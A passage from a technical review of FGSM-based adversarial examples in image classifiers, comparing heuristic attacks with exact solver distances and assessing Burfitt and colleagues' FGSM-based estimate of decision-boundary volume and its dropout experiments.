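and the loss is highest there. With $v = -1$ the slope has reversed completely, so the peak is halfway along the step. With $v = 0.8$ it is five steps away. SORA keeps a running average of $v$ over the training batches, uses this formula with an upper limit, and draws the step for each coordinate at random between zero and the result. Teymourian and colleagues report that it consistently prevents catastrophic overfitting and is at least as robust as earlier fast methods, with the same settings for every dataset and network.

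SORA is a training method, and it chooses its step to maximize the loss rather than to find the first boundary crossing. Its curvature signal would also be useful in a measurement, but computing the second gradient there would double the number of backward passes. Comparing the logit margins at both ends of the step detects much of the same curvature without a second gradient.

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, approach the problem through the loss function. As a function of the logits, cross-entropy has a curvature of at most ½, which leads to an upper bound on the loss after any change $\delta$:

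$$L(f(x+\delta)) \le L(f(x)) + (f(x+\delta) - f(x)) \cdot \nabla_f L + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2^2$$

Here $f$ is the vector of logits and $\nabla_f L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to them at $x$. You and Lee train networks to minimise the right-hand side instead of the loss itself. The last term penalises every large change in the logits, including one that makes the network more confident in the correct class. This probably discourages the odd solution in which FGSM examples become easier to classify than the originals. The term also keeps working when the network is so confident that $\nabla_f L$ has nearly vanished. You and Lee report better robustness when they add the bound to existing fast methods, and attribute this to a smoother loss surface. The bound still covers only the changes that the training attack produces, so a weak attack can leave other directions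 unprotected.

### Does FGSM suit ReLU networks?

Burfitt and colleagues justify using FGSM partly by saying that it performs well with ReLU networks, because a linear attack works well on a piecewise linear function. They cite Andriushchenko and Flammarion, but that paper supports only a weaker claim, and some of its results are evidence against the one Burfitt and colleagues make.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion make the familiar point that FGSM finds the best possible change if the gradient of the loss is constant throughout the box. But their experiments vary the training method and the step size, not the type of unit, so they can't show that ReLU networks are better suited to FGSM than others. The networks in which FGSM failed completely were ReLU networks, and in the four-filter example the switching of ReLUs ruined the gradient.

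Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured how far the loss of a ReLU network departs from its linear approximation. They changed every coordinate by 8/255, then undid the change in various fractions of the coordinates, which reduced its Euclidean norm but not its max norm. The approximation error, averaged over 512 CIFAR-10 images, grew with the Euclidean norm. It was much larger for FGSM changes than for random ones of the same size, in both a normally trained network and a PGD-trained one. FGSM therefore makes a change with about the largest Euclidean norm that its max-norm limit allows, in a direction where the approximation is especially poor.

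Tramèr and colleagues measured the loss FGSM reached on several MNIST networks as a percentage of the loss from a strong iterative attack, which allows a rough comparison between types of unit. On ordinarily trained convolutional networks with ReLUs throughout, FGSM reached 17%, 23% and 25%. On a network with a smooth function, tanh, in its convolutional layers, it reached 25%. It did best on a fully connected ReLU network, at 49%, and Tramèr and colleagues describe that network as very close to linear after adversarial training. The comparison is weak because the networks differ in more than their units, and the tanh network also has one ReLU layer. Still, the results don't suggest that ReLUs make FGSM more reliable, and the way the layers are connected may matter more.

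Burfitt and colleagues have a better argument in the size of their steps, which are 10 to 100 times smaller than 8/255. This fits well with the results of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who found that the linear approximation was more accurate for smaller changes and that FGSM training on CIFAR-10 collapsed only at steps larger than 6/255.

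## How far FGSM's distances lie from the true ones

The arguments so far explain how FGSM can miss a nearby boundary, but not how often it does so in trained networks or by how much. The best evidence comes from comparing FGSM's distances with the exact ones, which a solver can find if the network is small enough.

### How a solver finds the exact distance

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) turns the search for the nearest adversarial example into a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The program minimises a distance $t$, and the constraints $-t \le x'_i - x_i \le t$ keep every coordinate of the altered input $x'$ within $t$ of the original input $x$. Further constraints require $x'$ to be a valid image and to fall in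 a different class.

The layers' multiplications and additions are already linear, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. Take a ReLU with input $z$ and output $h$, where $z$ can range from a negative number $\underline{z}$ to a positive number $\overline{z}$. Tjeng and colleagues give it a switch variable $a$, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \overline{z}\,a, \qquad h \le z - \underline{z}\,(1 - a)$$

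If $a = 1$, the second and fourth constraints force $h = z$, so the unit is active. If $a = 0$, the first and third force $h = 0$.

A solver typically starts by letting every switch take any value between 0 and 1. This gives an ordinary linear program, whose answer is never larger than the true distance because it allows more than the real network does. If some switches come out as fractions, the solver picks one, splits the problem into cases with $a = 0$ and $a = 1$, and solves both. It drops any case whose lower bound exceeds the distance of an adversarial example it already has. When no cases remain, the best example found is the nearest one, up to the solver's numerical tolerance.

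Heuristic attacks speed up this search because starting with a close adversarial example lets the solver drop more cases. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) also uses attacks this way, to limit the region that GeoCert, another exact method, must search.

The number of cases can still grow exponentially, but many ReLUs need no switch, especially when the box is small. Suppose a unit's input is $2u_1 - 3u_2 + 0.5$, which equals 0.4 at the point $(0.4, 0.3)$. If each coordinate can move by 0.05, the input changes by at most $5 \times 0.05 = 0.25$ and stays positive, so the unit is always active and the solver can treat it as linear. If each coordinate can move by 0.1, the input ranges from −0.1 to 0.9 and the unit needs a switch.

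Tjeng and colleagues first compute these ranges by simple arithmetic, then use slower, tighter methods only for units that remain undecided. On a convolutional MNIST network trained for robustness, their solver averaged 3.5 seconds per image to decide whether an adversarial example existed within 0.1. When they computed the ranges without using the limits of the box, the average rose to 58 seconds. For one MNIST network, they found an adversarial example within 0.1 for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the others had none. Across the networks they tested, the solver found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based attack did.

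### Seven attacks against the exact distance

Marro and Lombardi used this solver, MIPVerify, to find out how closely heuristic attacks approximate the max-norm distance to the boundary. They took about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they built three small ReLU networks, with between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and trained each one in three ways:

- ordinary training
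- adversarial training with PGD, at ε = 0.05 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10
- the same adversarial training with pruning and an extra loss term for the ReLUs

The networks had to be small because the solver is slow; the whole experiment took about 45,000 core-hours. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks classified only 48% to 56% of test images correctly.

They ran seven attacks on every image: FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, the basic iterative method (BIM), the Carlini–Wagner attack, the Brendel–Bethge attack and uniform random noise. BIM takes small sign steps, as PGD does. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises a combination of distance and a penalty for staying in the original class, and the Brendel–Bethge attack is another iterative method.

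The shortest distance any of the seven attacks found was very close to the exact one. With parameters chosen for accuracy, it was on average 4.09% too long on MNIST and 2.21% too long on CIFAR-10. With faster settings, it was 4.65% and 2.04% too long. Marro and Lombardi also fitted a straight line relating the attacks' distances to the exact ones. The average $R^2$, the share of the variation the line accounts for, was between 0.990 and 0.998.

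FGSM contributed almost nothing to this accuracy. When Marro and Lombardi removed it from the pool, the average overestimate stayed the same to two decimal places on both datasets. The next table gives each attack's results on its own, with the parameters chosen for accuracy, averaged over the nine networks for each dataset.

| Attack | MNIST: overestimate | MNIST: $R^2$ | CIFAR-10: overestimate | CIFAR-10: $R^2$ |
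|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 10.9% | 0.966 | 20.0% | 0.934 |
| PGD | 11.0% | 0.975 | 19.4% | 0.952 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 0.910 | 10.7% | 0.926 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 0.812 | 508.7% | 0.174 |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 0.923 | 6.1% | 0.989 |
| FGSM | 44.4% | 0.761 | 31.8% | 0.847 |
| Uniform noise | 414.5% | 0.623 | 1,206.8% | 0.910 |
| All seven | 4.1% | 0.992 | 2.2% | 0.997 |

FGSM's distances were about 1.4 times the true ones on MNIST and 1.3 times on CIFAR-10. It found an adversarial example at some step size for 99.7% of the MNIST images and all of the CIFAR-10 images. Marro and Lombardi searched along the ray in FGSM's direction, first trying a series of shrinking step sizes and then running 20 rounds of bisection. That many rounds narrow an interval to about a millionth of its length, so a coarse search cannot explain the overestimate. Nearly all of the overestimate must come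 from FGSM's direction, except where bisection found a later crossing of the boundary instead of the first.

Recomputing the gradient removes much of the error. On MNIST, PGD's overestimate was a quarter of FGSM's, which fits the remark in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that repeated sign steps work better than a single one. On CIFAR-10, PGD still had about three fifths of FGSM's error, while DeepFool had less than a fifth. DeepFool may have done so well there because it checks the distance to each rival class, and networks that are right only half the time probably have several close rivals for many images. Marro and Lombardi did not test this explanation.

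The Brendel–Bethge result shows that comparisons between attacks can depend on the choice of parameters. Marro and Lombardi spent about three months choosing the parameters by hand, but the attack overestimated the CIFAR-10 distances by 509%. With the faster settings, it overestimated them by 51%, which is still worse than FGSM. FGSM's only parameters are those of the search, and its results were the same in both settings.

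### Can one correct FGSM's distances?

FGSM's error on MNIST varies from image to image, so dividing all its distances by 1.44 would not correct them. With an $R^2$ of 0.76, the errors left after the best straight-line correction have a standard deviation about half that of the true distances. For the full pool on MNIST, the figure is about a tenth.

On CIFAR-10, the distances found with random noise were 13 times too long, but they were easier to correct than FGSM's, with an $R^2$ of 0.91 compared with 0.85. Noise has no preferred direction, so its distances may reflect how far away the boundary is in general. FGSM moves each image in one direction, which works very well for some images and poorly for others.

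FGSM's accuracy also varied between networks. The standard deviation of its average overestimate was 16 percentage points across the nine MNIST networks and 11 points across the nine CIFAR-10 networks. Two thirds of the networks had adversarial training, and FGSM may be less accurate on those, so the averages in the table may overstate its error on ordinarily trained networks. The pool as a whole was less accurate after PGD training for all six architectures, and on one MNIST architecture its overestimate rose from 4.5% to 8.8%.

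A selection effect may also work in the other direction. Marro and Lombardi left out images for which the solver did not reach a proven optimum, on average 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images. For one ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, this removed 44% of the images. Optima are hardest to prove when many ReLUs can switch on or off near the image. These switches create kinks in the network's function, which are also one of the causes of FGSM's errors. The excluded images may therefore have been harder for FGSM than the others.

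### From an overestimate to a detection rate

People who use FGSM with a fixed ε care more about the detection rate than the average distance. One can relate the two under some simplifying assumptions.

Let $d$ be a point's true distance and $r$ the ratio of the first-crossing distance to it. The ray reaches the boundary within ε if $rd \le \varepsilon$, or $d \le \varepsilon/r$. Among points within ε of a smooth boundary, the distances are spread almost evenly between 0 and ε when ε is small, so the chance that a point with ratio $r$ satisfies this condition is $1/r$. If the ratio is unrelated to the distance and no step jumps over the other class, then

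$$\text{detection rate} = \text{average of } \frac{1}{r} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\text{average of } r}$$

The inequality holds for any set of positive numbers. An average ratio of 1.44 gives a detection rate of at least 69%, and an average of 1.32 gives at least 76%.

The true rate could be much higher than these minimums. If every point has a ratio of 1.44, FGSM finds 69% of the points within ε. If nine points in ten have a ratio of 1 and the tenth has a ratio of 5.4, the average is still 1.44, but FGSM finds 92%. The low $R^2$ suggests that the ratios vary a lot, so 69% is probably too low.

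The assumption that the ratio is unrelated to distance is the weak point when ε is very small. Marro and Lombardi compare the mean distance that an attack finds with the mean exact distance, so images far from the boundary largely determine the result. Suppose that 90 images are 0.1 from the boundary and FGSM overestimates their distances by 40%, and the other 10 are 0.002 away. If FGSM gets those 10 distances exactly right, the overall overestimate is 39.9%. If it triples them, the overall overestimate is 40.4%. With ε = 0.003, FGSM would find all 10 near points in the first case and none in the second, even though the published average would be nearly the same.

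### A second exact study

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) had already compared an attack's distances with exact ones on a much smaller scale. They used the Reluplex solver, which decides whether any adversarial example exists within a given distance, and varied the distance until they had located the minimum to within 0.001. Their network had three layers of 24 hidden units. For each of ten MNIST images, they looked for the nearest input in each of the nine other classes, which made 90 problems.

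Reluplex finished 38 of these problems for the ordinarily trained network in the max norm. On those 38, the Carlini–Wagner attack had found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.042, while the true average was 0.038. Reluplex improved on the attack by an average of 11.6%. For a version of the network trained on PGD examples, Reluplex finished 81 problems, and the average improvement was again 11.6%.

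Carlini and colleagues state that single-step methods such as FGSM do substantially worse, but they give no figure. For the iterative attack, the nearest adversarial example was in some cases 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. In the most extreme cases, the gradient had initially led the search away from the nearest example. Gradient descent found it if they first moved the image a little towards it, but random first moves did not help much. An iterative attack can recover from a bad first step if later gradients are better, but FGSM cannot because it computes the gradient only once.

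These distances are to particular target classes, so they are usually longer than the distance to the nearest boundary. An attack can overestimate the distance to most classes and still give an accurate distance to the nearest one.

### Stronger attacks as a yardstick

Exact solvers become impractical for large networks, so most comparisons use the shortest distance that some stronger attack has found. These comparisons understate FGSM's error, because the stronger attack also overestimates the distance. Marro and Lombardi's figures show roughly by how much. On MNIST, FGSM's distances were 44% longer than the exact ones but only about 30% longer than PGD's. On CIFAR-10, they were 32% longer than the exact ones, but the error would have appeared to be 10% with PGD as the reference, 24% with DeepFool, and 29% with the shortest distance from the full pool of attacks.

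PGD is a fixed-budget attack, but one can still get a distance by repeating it with different budgets, as Marro and Lombardi did.

Minimum-norm attacks have a term or a rule that pulls them back towards the original input. The Carlini–Wagner attack, in the form that Carlini and colleagues used, minimises

$$d(x, x') + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \ne k} f_i(x') - f_k(x'),\; 0\right)$$

where $k$ is the target class and $c$ is a positive constant. The second term is positive until $k$ has the highest logit, after which it vanishes and only the distance is left to reduce.

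Two newer attacks control the distance more directly. FAB, Croce and Hein's fast adaptive boundary attack, moves to a linear approximation of the boundary near its current point, biasing each move towards the original input. Once it has crossed the boundary, it steps back towards that input. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) adjusts the limit on the perturbation's size, shrinking it when the current point is in another class and enlarging it otherwise. Both attacks take most of their steps close to the boundary.

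Burfitt and colleagues support their choice of FGSM by citing a plot in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, that compares FGSM with a strong PGD attack on MNIST networks over a range of ε. But Raghunathan and colleagues warn in the same paper that FGSM can do much less damage than the best attack where the loss function curves sharply.

Comparing error rates at the same ε can prove that FGSM misses points, but not that it finds nearly all of them. If PGD raises the error rate to 50% and FGSM raises it only to 40%, FGSM missed at least 10% of the images. If both reach 50%, they may have missed the same images. The certificates in the paper give an upper limit on the error that any attack could cause, so the true worst-case error rate lies between the PGD result and that limit.

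At very small ε, a plot of this kind would show little about FGSM's reliability even if the true distances were known exactly. If 1% of the test images are within 0.001 of the boundary and FGSM finds only half of them, its error rate is just half a percentage point below the correct one, and the two curves would look almost identical.

### Steps smaller than a grey level

Burfitt and colleagues use steps of 0.0003 to 0.003, all smaller than one grey level (about 0.0039). Robustness studies rarely look at distances this short. Marro and Lombardi use one grey level as their threshold for a small error, and FGSM's distance was within that threshold of the true one for 28% of the MNIST images and 69% of the CIFAR-10 images. An error they count as small can therefore exceed the longest step Burfitt and colleagues use. The Reluplex study's precision of 0.001 would also be too coarse for these steps,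 although MIPVerify's absolute tolerance of 0.00001 is fine enough.

Burfitt and colleagues argue that short distances compensate for FGSM's lower accuracy. Small steps reduce the errors caused by curvature and kinks, but not the wrong signs caused by a third class. Neither Marro and Lombardi's averages nor Burfitt and colleagues' experiments include a detection rate at steps of 0.003 or less, so we cannot tell from them which effect matters more.

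Burfitt and colleagues plotted the estimated boundary volume of ten MNIST networks over a range of ε, which provides indirect evidence. They expected the volume to grow more slowly at larger ε as FGSM became less accurate, and saw this in two of their three kinds of measurement. This is consistent with FGSM finding a smaller share of the near points as ε grows. The plot can't show how large that share is at small ε, because an attack that always found two thirds of the near points would produce a straight line, as would a perfect attack.

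A first check could use UG100, the dataset of exact and heuristic adversarial examples that Marro and Lombardi published. One could pick out the images whose exact distance is below 0.003 and count how many also have an FGSM distance below 0.003. Few images would qualify. If the distances for a network were spread evenly between 0 and 0.08, for example, about 80 of the 2,241 MNIST images would. Those images would also be ordinary test images, while Burfitt and colleagues sample points with random changes to every pixel.

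A direct test on such points looks feasible, at least for the simplest networks. The fully connected networks that Burfitt and colleagues trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST have one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, as does Marro and Lombardi's largest MNIST network. For an ordinarily trained network with this architecture, MIPVerify found a proven optimum for 95% of the MNIST images without restricting the search to small distances.

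The problem becomes much easier when ε is 0.003. Burfitt and colleagues draw the initial weights from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is about 0.05 for a layer with 784 inputs, so the absolute weights of a hidden unit add up to about 32. Changing every pixel by 0.003 therefore moves the unit's input by at most 0.095. For a typical MNIST image, the inputs to the hidden units have a standard deviation of about 0.47, so roughly 16 of the 100 units could switch on or off. With ε = 0.1, practically all 100 could. Training changes the weights, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but 16 units have about 66,000 on/off combinations ($2^{16}$), compared with about $10^{30}$ ($2^{100}$) for all 100.

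Only the points that FGSM failed to flip would need checking. If 5% of the sampled points are within ε and FGSM finds 90% of those, about 50 of every 10,000 unflipped points would be misses. If FGSM found only 80%, there would be about 100, so checking 10,000 unflipped points could easily be enough to distinguish the two rates. At 3.5 seconds per point, the average for Tjeng and colleagues' convolutional network, this would take about ten hours.

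## Measuring the volume of a decision boundary with FGSM

A solver could show how often FGSM misses the boundary near individual points. Burfitt and colleagues instead sample such points to estimate how much decision boundary a network has.

### Why measure area, and why use a layer

A boundary that twists around individual training examples has more surface than one that runs smoothly between the classes. The twists often reflect accidents of the training set, so Burfitt and colleagues expect a network with a smaller boundary to do better on new data. This can only hold among networks that have learned the same task reasonably well, because a network that puts every input in one class has no boundary but is useless.

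In two dimensions, one could trace the boundary and measure its length. This is infeasible for images with 784 pixels, because a grid with 100 values per pixel would have $100^{784}$ points. Persistent homology, a standard way to describe a shape by its holes and connected parts, also requires too much computation in high dimensions.

Burfitt and colleagues instead measure the volume of a thin layer that extends a distance ε to each side of the boundary. Its volume is about 2ε times the boundary's area, just as the volume of a coat of paint is its thickness times the area of the wall. Estimating the volume only requires a way to decide whether a point is in the layer, which FGSM provides.

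### Weyl's tube formula

Hermann Weyl published an exact formula for the volume of such a layer in 1939. For a hypersurface, which has one dimension fewer than the space around it, the formula reduces to

$$V(\varepsilon) = 2\varepsilon\left(k_0 + \frac{\varepsilon^2 k_2}{3} + \frac{\varepsilon^4 k_4}{15} + \dots\right)$$

Here $k_0$ is the area of the surface, and $k_2$, $k_4$ and so on depend on how it curves. When ε is small enough, the first term dominates and the volume is proportional to the area.

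A sphere of radius $r$ in three dimensions is easy to check. The layer is what remains of a ball of radius $r + \varepsilon$ after removing a ball of radius $r - \varepsilon$, and its volume is

$$\tfrac{4}{3}\pi\left((r+\varepsilon)^3 - (r-\varepsilon)^3\right) = 2\varepsilon\left(4\pi r^2 + \frac{4\pi\varepsilon^2}{3}\right)$$

So $k_0$ is the area $4\pi r^2$, and $k_2$ is $4\pi$. With $r = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the second term adds only 0.33% to the first.

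In high dimensions, ε may have to be much smaller. For a surface that curves like a sphere of radius $r$ in $k$ directions and is flat in the others, the second term is $\frac{k(k-1)}{6}(\varepsilon/r)^2$ times the first. If a boundary in 784 dimensions curved this way in all 783 of its directions, keeping the second term below 1% of the first would require an ε of about $r/3{,}200$. If it curved in only ten directions, about $r/39$ would be enough. Burfitt and colleagues cite evidence that boundaries near images are flat in almost all directions, which would make the first term accurate over a much wider range of ε.

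Weyl's formula requires distances in the Euclidean norm, while FGSM works in the max norm. Burfitt and colleagues argue that in high dimensions the two norms differ by a nearly constant factor, which would not affect comparisons between networks.

The layer must also not overlap itself. Suppose a thin sliver of one class lies between two parallel sheets of boundary 0.001 apart. With ε = 0.001, the layers around the two sheets would have a combined thickness of 0.004 if they were separate, but they overlap and fill only 0.003. The area estimated from the volume is then a quarter too low, even if the attack finds every point in the layer.

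Finally, the surface must be smooth, but the boundary of a ReLU network has folds. Burfitt and colleagues acknowledge that an explicit tube formula is harder to obtain for such surfaces, and rely on the fact that a smooth surface can approximate a folded one arbitrarily closely. A simple case suggests that folds introduce little error when ε is small. Where two flat pieces meet at a right angle, the layer gains a quarter of a disc on the outside of the fold and loses a small square to overlap on the inside. The net change is $(\pi/4 - 1)\varepsilon^2 \approx -0.21\varepsilon^2$ per unit length of fold, while the flat pieces contribute in proportion to ε.

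The places where three classes meet require a similar correction, because each sheet of boundary between two classes ends there. Lezeau and Lotz (2026) explain why these edges need care in *Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks*. Weyl's layer contains only points reached by moving at right angles to the surface. For a line segment in the plane, this layer is a rectangle, while the set of all points within ε of the segment also includes a half-disc at each end. An attack that searches for any boundary within ε measures the larger set. Burfitt and colleagues expect the effect of these junctions to be negligible when ε is small.

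Lezeau and Lotz also bound the layer's volume for networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, without assuming that the layer doesn't overlap itself. If a point is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\rho$, the probability that it lies within a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of the boundary is at most a constant times $\varepsilon/\rho$ when that ratio is small. The main condition is that the gradient of the score difference between two classes is nonzero wherever the difference is zero. For one hidden layer of $w$ units with fixed-precision weights and $n$ inputs, the constant grows no faster than $w^n$. With 100 units and 784 inputs, $w^n$ is $10^{1568}$, so the bound is too loose to replace a measurement. The theorems also exclude ReLU networks, the kind that Burfitt and colleagues measure.

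### The procedure

For a chosen region $U$ of the input space, the estimate takes four steps.

1. Draw a large number $l$ of points uniformly at random from $U$.
2. Run FGSM from each point.
3. Count the points for which FGSM finds an input in another class within ε.
4. Divide the count by $l$.

Burfitt and colleagues define the volume as this share, in the limit of a very large sample, multiplied by the volume of $U$. In practice they set the volume of $U$ to 1 and report the share itself. This is sensible because the true volumes are awkwardly small. For example, a 784-dimensional box with sides of 0.4 has a volume of about $10^{-312}$. But the result then measures how densely the boundary fills the region, so results from boxes of different sizes are not comparable.

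FGSM also needs a label for each point. The paper's formula takes "a label $y$", but Burfitt and colleagues don't say which label a randomly sampled point gets. As with misclassified images, any label other than the network's own prediction can cause misses. If a region straddles a boundary between two classes and every point in it gets the first class's label, FGSM pushes the points already in the second class further from the boundary. It would then miss about half of the points near the boundary. Burfitt and colleagues have released a TensorFlow implementation, and anyone who reuses it should check how it assigns labels.

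### Three regions

The simplest region is the whole input cube, $[0,1]^n$, and Burfitt and colleagues call the resulting measurement Bvol. A random point in this cube looks like television static. Most of the boundary there is irrelevant to telling a shirt from a coat, and saturated gradients are more likely to affect these random points.

For TrainBvol, the region consists of boxes around the training images. Each sampled point is a randomly chosen training image with every pixel changed by a random amount between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. In most of the experiments $\delta$ is 0.2, so the points are very noisy versions of real images.

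LAdvBvol is meant to capture how much the decision boundary twists where it has to separate the classes. Burfitt and colleagues take two training examples with different labels and use ten rounds of bisection to find a point on the line between them where the predicted class changes. They repeat this for 10,000 random pairs and then sample from boxes of half-width δ around the crossing points.

LAdvBvol can count a substantial share of the points even when ε is much smaller than δ, such as 0.001 compared with 0.2. Suppose the boundary is a hyperplane through the centre of an MNIST box, with coefficients that all have the same size. The random changes to the 784 pixels mostly cancel, so the max-norm distance from a sampled point to the boundary is typically about 0.004, and roughly 19% of the points are within 0.001 of the boundary.

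The same cancellation limits what TrainBvol can detect. If a training image is 0.05 from such a flat boundary, a sampled point would have to move 12 standard deviations towards the boundary to reach it, which practically never happens. Only images within about 0.015 of the boundary contribute much. These numbers are rough, because a real boundary is not flat across the whole box and large random changes can shift a network's logits systematically. But they suggest that TrainBvol depends heavily on how many training images lie very close to a boundary, as well as on how much the boundary twists.

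### Overlaps and edges

If boxes overlap, choosing a box and then a point inside it oversamples the shared part. Burfitt and colleagues chose δ from the smallest max-norm distance between training images of different classes, which was 0.737 on MNIST (between a 1 and a 7), 0.318 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.22 on CIFAR-10. They argue that boxes with δ below these distances don't overlap, but two boxes of half-width δ are only certain to be separate if their centres are more than 2δ apart. With δ = 0.2, images of different classes are always that far apart on MNIST, but not always on the other two datasets. Images of the same class can be closer still.

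Overlapping boxes in high dimensions usually share very little of their volume. Two boxes with sides of 0.4 whose centres differ by 0.1 in a single pixel share 75% of their volume. If the centres differ by 0.1 in 100 pixels, the shared fraction is $0.75^{100}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-13}$. Only near-duplicate images would have boxes that overlap noticeably.

With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.003, an FGSM step moves about six pixels of a typical MNIST point outside its box, so the boundary it finds may also lie just outside the box. Burfitt and colleagues argue that this hardly affects the volume, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. The shortest path from a boundary point near a face of the box should therefore run nearly parallel to that face rather than out through it. Lezeau and Lotz avoid the problem in their proof by also considering the boundary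 in a ball slightly larger than the one they sample from.

### Sampling error

The size of the random error doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Each sampled point produces a yes or a no, and estimating the share of yeses is the same problem as estimating the share of voters who support a candidate. If the true share is $p$ and the points are independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{l}}$$

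The number of dimensions can affect $p$, but it doesn't otherwise appear in this formula.

Burfitt and colleagues used $l = 100{,}000$ throughout. If $p$ is 10%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points, or one fiftieth of the estimate. If $p$ is 0.1%, the margin is about 0.02 points, or a fifth of the estimate. They also calculate that the probability of an error of a full percentage point is about two in a billion. This is reassuring if $p$ is 10%, but it is much less useful if $p$ is 0.1%, because a full point is then ten times $p$ itself.

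Making ε too small increases the relative error for a fixed number of points. When $p$ is small and proportional to ε, cutting ε by a factor of ten requires ten times as many points for the same relative precision. Burfitt and colleagues tested the sample size on a fully connected MNIST network and found that all three measurements were stable by about 6,000 points.

For LAdvBvol, the error may be larger than the formula gives. With 100,000 points and 10,000 boundary points, each box has ten samples on average. If samples from the same box tend to have the same result, they add less information than ten independent samples would. If all ten always had the same result, the effective sample size would be 10,000, and the margin of error for a share of 10% would grow from 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

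None of these calculations covers the points that FGSM misses, and a larger sample doesn't bring them back.

### The choice of FGSM and of ε

Burfitt and colleagues choose FGSM mainly for its speed. Their experiments involve at least 480 trained networks. Measuring each network twice, with 100,000 points per measurement, already requires 96 million gradients with FGSM. An attack with 20 gradient steps per point would need almost two billion. Burfitt and colleagues rely on short distances to make up for FGSM's lower accuracy.

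The table shows the step sizes they used. "FC" stands for fully connected and "Conv" for convolutional.

| Network | ε for Bvol | ε for TrainBvol | ε for LAdvBvol | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, FC | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.0008 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, FC | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.0008 | 0.2 |
| MNIST, Conv | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Conv | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
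| CIFAR-10, Conv | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |

Since ε varies between networks, we can't use the raw values to compare the amount of boundary in a convolutional network and a fully connected one. We would at least have to divide each value by its network's ε. Burfitt and colleagues compare only networks with the same architecture and dataset, for which the settings are constant.

They picked each ε from the lower part of a range in which the measured volume grew roughly linearly, as Weyl's first term predicts. They also found that ten MNIST networks ranked in the same order by measured volume at every ε they tried.

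This is useful evidence that the ranking of those ten networks isn't due to one particular choice of ε. The ranking could still be wrong, because FGSM could miss a larger share of points on some networks than on others at every ε. The ordering also didn't hold in all of the experiments. On MNIST, Burfitt and colleagues found that the dropout rate with the smallest TrainBvol was higher when they used a larger ε. They attribute this shift to curvature, which they found to be weaker in networks trained with more dropout, and give it as a reason to keep ε small.

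### The dropout experiments

Burfitt and colleagues applied dropout to the last hidden layer, varying the dropout rate (the share of units disabled at each training step) from 0 to 0.5. At each rate, they trained ten networks from different random starting weights.

The fully connected networks had one hidden layer of 100 units for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and three layers of 1,024 units for CIFAR-10. The convolutional networks had two or three convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer. Some MNIST networks were trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and others with Adam, which adapts the size of the update for each weight. The networks for the other datasets were trained with Adam.

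The results omit Bvol because it was too noisy to be informative. The next table summarises the other two measurements. Its "epochs" column gives the length of training without dropout and with dropout at a rate of 0.5.

| Network | Epochs | Dropout with best test accuracy | TrainBvol as dropout rises | LAdvBvol as dropout rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Conv, SGD | 200 to 450 | highest rates | falls throughout | rises throughout |
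| MNIST, Conv, Adam | 50 to 125 | about 0.4 | lowest at 0.3 | generally rises |
| Fashion-MNIST, Conv | 50 to 125 | 0.3 to 0.4 | lowest at about 0.3 | rises slightly |
| CIFAR-10, Conv | 30 to 80 | 0.3 to 0.5 | lowest at 0.2 to 0.3 | rises slightly, with much noise |
| MNIST, FC, SGD | 100 | about 0.1 | lowest at 0.1 to 0.15 | falls throughout |
| MNIST, FC, Adam | 70 to 220 | about 0.1 | lowest at 0.1 to 0.15 | rises throughout |
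| Fashion-MNIST, FC | 100 | where LAdvBvol peaks | falls throughout | rises, then falls |
| CIFAR-10, FC | 25 to 50 | peaks at 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35 | tends to move opposite to LAdvBvol | dips at 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35 |

For the convolutional networks, TrainBvol reaches its minimum at or slightly below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy, much as Burfitt and colleagues hoped. This holds on three datasets and, on MNIST, with two training algorithms. It is the paper's best evidence that the measurement captures something relevant to performance, even with an attack as crude as FGSM.

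LAdvBvol is harder to interpret. It generally rises with dropout in the convolutional networks, including over the range where accuracy improves. Burfitt and colleagues suggest a trade-off in which dropout makes the boundary between classes more complex while simplifying it around the training data, up to a point.

The rise in LAdvBvol may have more to do with longer training than with dropout. Networks with more dropout take longer to learn, so Burfitt and colleagues trained them for more epochs in six of the eight experiments. LAdvBvol generally rose in five of those six. In the other two, which used a fixed number of epochs, it fell throughout or rose and then fell. Eight experiments are too few to settle the question, but measuring the networks at several points during training would help to separate the two effects.

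The fully connected networks show no consistent pattern. On MNIST, TrainBvol again reaches its minimum near the best accuracy, but LAdvBvol moves in opposite directions depending on the training algorithm. On Fashion-MNIST, the best accuracy coincides with a maximum of LAdvBvol, while on CIFAR-10 it coincides with minima of LAdvBvol. Burfitt and colleagues say that in all these cases the best accuracy occurs near a turning point of one measurement or the other.

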